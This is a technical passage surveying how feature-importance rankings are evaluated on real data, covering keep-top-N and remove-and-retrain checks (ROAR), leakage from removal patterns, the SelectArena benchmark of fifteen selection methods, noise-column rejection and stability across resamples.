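The true feature ranking for a real table is unknown, so a tester cannot compute a rank correlation or an F1 score. Testers usually measure prediction instead. If a ranking is good, its top features alone should predict the outcome well, or a model should get much worse when it loses them. Both checks score sets of features, so they test the order of a ranking only indirectly.

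### Keeping the top features

*Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* uses two versions of the first check. Both plot test performance against N, the number of top features kept from each ranking. In the zero-out version, Chang and colleagues set all other features to 0 and run the network they have already trained. In the retrain version, they train a new network of the same design on only the top N features. They take zero-out to measure how well a ranking describes a particular network, and retraining to measure which features matter for that kind of network in general.

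The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same ranking. An example is the redundant pair from earlier sections, where Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + 0.3·X3 + noise and X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the explained variance, out of a possible 1.04, assuming every network is as good as possible (calculated here).

| Features kept | Other features zeroed | Network retrained |
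|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| X3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The original network gives X1 a weight of only 0.5 because X2 supplies the other half. A retrained network can raise that weight. At N = 2, the ranking that starts with X1 and X2 therefore scores better under zero-out, while the one that starts with X1 and X3 scores better under retraining. A ranking by conditional importance, which puts X3 first, scores much worse at N = 1 under both versions, although it is correct by its own definition.

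Top-N curves show some errors much more clearly than others. On "Interaction", the ten truly most important features explain 60% of the variance after retraining, while ten random features explain 4% on average, because the model needs both features in a pair to predict their product. On "No Interaction", replacing x20 with a null feature in the top 20 lowers R² by 0.0002, which is too little to detect in a practical experiment (both comparisons calculated here).

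Chang and colleagues ran these checks with five-fold cross-validation on 9,105 hospital records, 39,797 news articles, 130,065 particle-physics events and 515,345 songs, with 47 to 90 features each. They skipped retraining on the songs because it took too long. The marginal ranking did well on the hospital and news data and badly on the other two datasets. Where they ran the checks both with and without retraining, retraining did not change whether it did well or badly. They recommend always running simple baselines like the marginal ranking, because the results give a hint of how complicated a dataset is.

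The hint is ambiguous, though, because a t-test or a correlation can fail when features interact, when single features have curved effects, or when near-duplicates fill the top of the list. Two more rankings that take little compute would help tell these causes apart. If mutual information does well where correlation fails, the effects are probably curved. If mRMR does well where mutual information fails, redundancy is the likelier cause. Interactions are the best guess only when all of these rankings fail and a forest or network ranking succeeds.

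### Removing the top features

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the retraining check round for image networks. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They call their benchmark ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and use the method under test to score every pixel of every image.
2. In each training and test image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
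3. Train five new networks from scratch on each modified dataset.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random pixels were lost. A bigger drop means a better ranking.

Removing pixels lowers a network's accuracy much less if the network is retrained on the altered images. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.68% of the time. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from showing the original network images unlike any it had seen in training.

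In this test, three popular ways of scoring pixels did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on data with a known answer, in which four of 16 features carry the signal. They gave it the worst possible ranking, with the four informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the top-ranked features were removed, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until removal reached the informative features. They present this as a case for retraining, and it is one for questions about the data. But the other 12 features all contain a disturbance that also contaminates the four informative ones, and the fitted linear model uses these 12 as suppressors to subtract it. The early fall in accuracy without retraining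 correctly shows that this model relies on them.

Hooker and colleagues note two limits of their method. The retrained network is not the one that produced the ranking, and accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature has been removed. In the redundant-pair example, removing X1 and X2 leaves 0.09 of the variance explained after retraining, while removing X1 and X3 leaves 0.90 (calculated here). The ranking that lists both near-copies first therefore scores better under removal, the opposite of the result from keeping and retraining. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top pixels instead of removing them, all the methods scored within a narrow range. The retrain version of Chang and colleagues' method may have the same problem, since many different small sets can do almost equally well when features overlap.

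### Leaks through the pattern of removal

The best-known criticism of ROAR is that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good method marks the object's pixels, and removing them leaves a blank patch on that side. The retrained network can use the patch to tell which side the object was on, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

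Rong and colleagues measured how much the pattern of removed pixels reveals about an image's class by training a network on the patterns alone, with no pixel values. On small images in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. This leak also made the results inconsistent. When they ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Filling the gaps with a noisy average of neighbouring pixels raised the correlation to 0.61. With that filling, retraining the network hardly changed the ranking of the methods, so they skip retraining and save about 99% of the computation.

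This repair doesn't work for tables. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that it depends on properties of images, and tables have no neighbouring pixels.

A single feature ranking for the whole dataset mostly avoids this leak, because the same columns are removed from every row and the pattern of removal carries no information about the outcome. The leak returns when each row has its own ranking. *Local MDI+* (2025) scores features separately for each observation. Its real-data test keeps each row's top features and replaces the rest with averages before retraining the model. A model could learn something from which columns hold an average, and this leak may account for part of Local MDI+'s lead in the test.

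Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also tends to favor methods that remove pixels in patches. They blurred the pixel scores before ranking them, which cannot add any information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and in 74 with another. Removing a random rectangle also scored better than removing random scattered pixels. With half of each bird photograph removed, retrained accuracy was 28% for the rectangle and 71% for the scattered pixels, where lower is better. Across methods, the patchiness of the removed area accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so those methods may have won partly because of the shape of the area they removed.

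Song and colleagues tested only images, but groups of correlated columns in a table are similar to blocks of neighbouring pixels. Removing the top-ranked features will hurt the model more if the ranking lists whole groups together than if it spreads its top places across groups.

Katakam applied ROAR to two real tables, using one ranking for each. The table of credit card customers shows a simpler way for the check to fail. His network classified 77.4% of the test customers correctly with all 23 features. About 22% of the customers in that dataset defaulted, so always predicting "no default" is right about 78% of the time. Accuracy therefore has almost no room to fall, whichever features are removed first. A tester should compare the full model with a constant guess before starting, and use a measure such as AUC when one class is much more common.

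### SelectArena

Schäfer and colleagues did not use ROAR for *SelectArena* because real tables contain so much redundancy. They screened 368 datasets and kept 71, leaving out synthetic data, tables made from text or images, and tables with fewer than ten features. The remaining datasets have between 57 and 595,206 rows and up to 22,215 features.

The 15 methods are 14 feature-ranking methods and a random-selection baseline. Each ranking method had to work for both classification and regression and appear in at least three of 33 surveys and related papers. The shuffle test and Deep Feature Selection were left out because each appeared in only one.

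Each method had an hour to return exactly k features. k ranged from one sixth to five sixths of the columns for tables with up to 100 features, and smaller shares for wider tables. Five models then learned from the chosen columns: a linear model, a random forest, boosted trees (LightGBM), a neural network (RealMLP) and a tabular foundation model (TabICLv2). With five values of k and three random seeds, this came to 79,875 runs.

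The table gives the main scores. Elo is the chess rating, computed here from how often one method's features beat another's, with random selection fixed at 1,000. Improvement is the average reduction in prediction error compared with random selection. Stability is 0 when a method's choices agree no more than chance and 1 when it chooses the same set every time. The last column gives the share of real features among those chosen after Schäfer and colleagues added noise features.

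| Method | Elo | Improvement over random (%) | Seconds per 1,000 features | Stability | Share of real columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest importance | 1,306 | 26.2 | 45 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Single decision tree | 1,262 | 23.8 | 16 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Elastic net | 1,249 | 21.9 | 2,401 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 1,246 | 23.8 | 51 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| F-test | 1,227 | 22.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
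| LASSO | 1,224 | 20.9 | 2,371 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Markov blanket | 1,218 | 21.2 | 21 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| ReliefF | 1,196 | 18.6 | 24,443 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| mRMR | 1,192 | 21.7 | 57 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Gain ratio | 1,182 | 19.5 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Forward search | 1,177 | 18.2 | 27,903 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Backward search | 1,167 | 11.4 | 27,019 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Leave-one-out refitting | 1,150 | 13.0 | 6,305 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
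| Random selection | 1,000 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Laplacian score | 965 | −18.6 | 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The forest's lead over the single tree and the other methods is modest. Its rating implies that it beats the F-test in about 61% of comparisons (calculated here), and the paper's significance test found it significantly better than only ReliefF, backward search, leave-one-out refitting and the two lowest-rated methods.

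The choice of prediction model mattered less than the choice of features. For any one selection method, improvements differed by at most 5.4 percentage points across the five models, whereas with TabICLv2 they differed by 15.8 points across the selection methods. Even the features chosen by the forest worked best with TabICLv2. That weakens one objection to the real-data results of Passemiers and colleagues, who used a forest for all their final predictions.

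Leave-one-out refitting did poorly, partly because 24% of its runs timed out after an hour. Near-duplicates and noise between training runs probably hurt it more. Its stability of 0.17 is the lowest of any real method.

The forward and backward searches ran out of time in nearly half their runs, and Schäfer and colleagues then added or removed features at random to reach the required number, k. Without this step, forward search fell below random selection, and backward search rose to first place, but only because backward search returned more features than allowed. They warn that these scores depend on the time limit and hardware, and that their implementations of several methods may be slower than those in a polished library. They add that LASSO, elastic net and the Markov blanket normally choose how many features to keep, so a fixed k may understate their performance.

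Schäfer and colleagues call the F-test the most balanced choice. It came fifth on Elo, took under a second per 1,000 features, and led on both stability and noise rejection. Based on the last two columns of the table, they recommend it above the other methods when people need to interpret the selected features.

### What rejecting noise columns measures

To test whether a method picks relevant features, Schäfer and colleagues added columns of normally distributed random numbers to each table. The number of added columns was 50%, 75% or 100% of the original number. They then scored the method by the share of its selected columns that were original, which is the same idea as Guyon and Elisseeff's fake features.

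Random selection already scores high on this measure. With half as many added columns as real ones, two thirds of all columns are real, so random selection should score about 0.67, and it scored 0.675. The F-test scored 0.92, so 8% of its picks were noise, compared with 32% for random selection. Forest importance was the best method for prediction, but 23% of its picks were noise, so it was not much better than chance at rejecting the added columns. The bias of impurity importance towards continuous null features probably explains part of that.

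Even a perfect ranking can score well below 1, because real tables already contain useless columns that cannot be distinguished from the added ones. Suppose 10 of 30 original columns matter, a tester adds 15 noise columns, and the method must pick 25. A perfect ranking picks the 10 that matter, then picks the other 15 at random from the 20 useless originals and 15 added columns. It scores 0.74 on average, just above the 0.67 of random picks (calculated here).

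The added columns are also the easiest possible case for a marginal test, because they are independent of the outcome and of every other column. The F-test typically errs by ranking a proxy too high, and this check adds no proxies. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that independent normal noise is simpler than what methods face in practice. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) compared random columns with noisy copies of real columns and with columns built by combining real ones. Every method selected fewer random columns than columns of either other kind, and the methods agreed most when the extra columns were random.

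The Laplacian score shows that a method can reject noise well and still select features that predict poorly. It doesn't use the outcome, and it ranks columns higher when their values are similar in similar samples. Columns of independent random numbers don't have that property, so the score rejected them nearly as well as mutual information did at the lowest noise level, and better once they made up half the table. The features it selected nevertheless predicted worse than features chosen at random.

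The Markov blanket method fails in the opposite direction. It repeatedly drops the feature that adds least to its five most correlated neighbours. Its share of real columns was 0.62, and it scored below random selection at every noise level. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it favours removing redundant features, which are common in real data. Redundant columns and noise columns both have a conditional importance near zero, but dropping a redundant column counts as a mistake, while dropping a noise column counts as a success. The method's selected features still reduced prediction error by 21%, close to the F-test's 23%, so discarding the redundant columns did little harm to prediction.

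### Stability across resamples

The F-test also led on stability. Schäfer and colleagues drew 25 bootstrap samples from each table, ran each method on every sample, and measured how much the selected feature sets overlapped beyond chance. Scores under 0.40 are usually considered poor and scores above 0.75 excellent, and no method averaged above 0.68. LASSO's score of 0.37 is consistent with its tendency to pick one feature arbitrarily from a correlated group. Most methods became less stable as the number of samples per feature fell.

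A method can be stable and wrong. The Laplacian score came second on stability because the relationships between columns barely change between resamples, which is also why it did well on noise. Resampling one table also overstates stability slightly, as cross-validation folds do. A correlation ranking that had to select half the columns of a table of pure noise would have a stability of about 0.1 across resamples of that table, but 0 across fresh tables (calculated here).

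Instability is still useful as a warning, since a ranking that changes with every resample cannot be right each time. Some of it is easy to remove. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) compares averaging the importance scores of several models with combining the models and computing importance once. Combining the models first gave rankings that agreed better across cross-validation folds, for every dataset, sample size and importance method tried. It also brought the scores much closer to the truth on three simulated rules with 20 features, using leave-one-out refitting of a foundation model. In that test, however, both approaches separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly.

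### Real data with a partly known rule

A few real datasets have labels computed from a known list of features. In *TabOmics*, López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) present a foundation model for tables with thousands of molecular measurements and few patients, and rank genes by how much attention the model gives them. On breast cancer data, the top genes included some of the PAM50 genes, which define the subtype labels the model was predicting. López-García and colleagues describe this overlap as agreement with the label definition, not as independent biological validation.

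That circularity is useful for testing a ranking method, because the inputs are real data with all their correlations and the genes behind the labels are known. The list of those genes is still an incomplete check on the ranking, because a high-ranked gene outside it may be a proxy for one on it.
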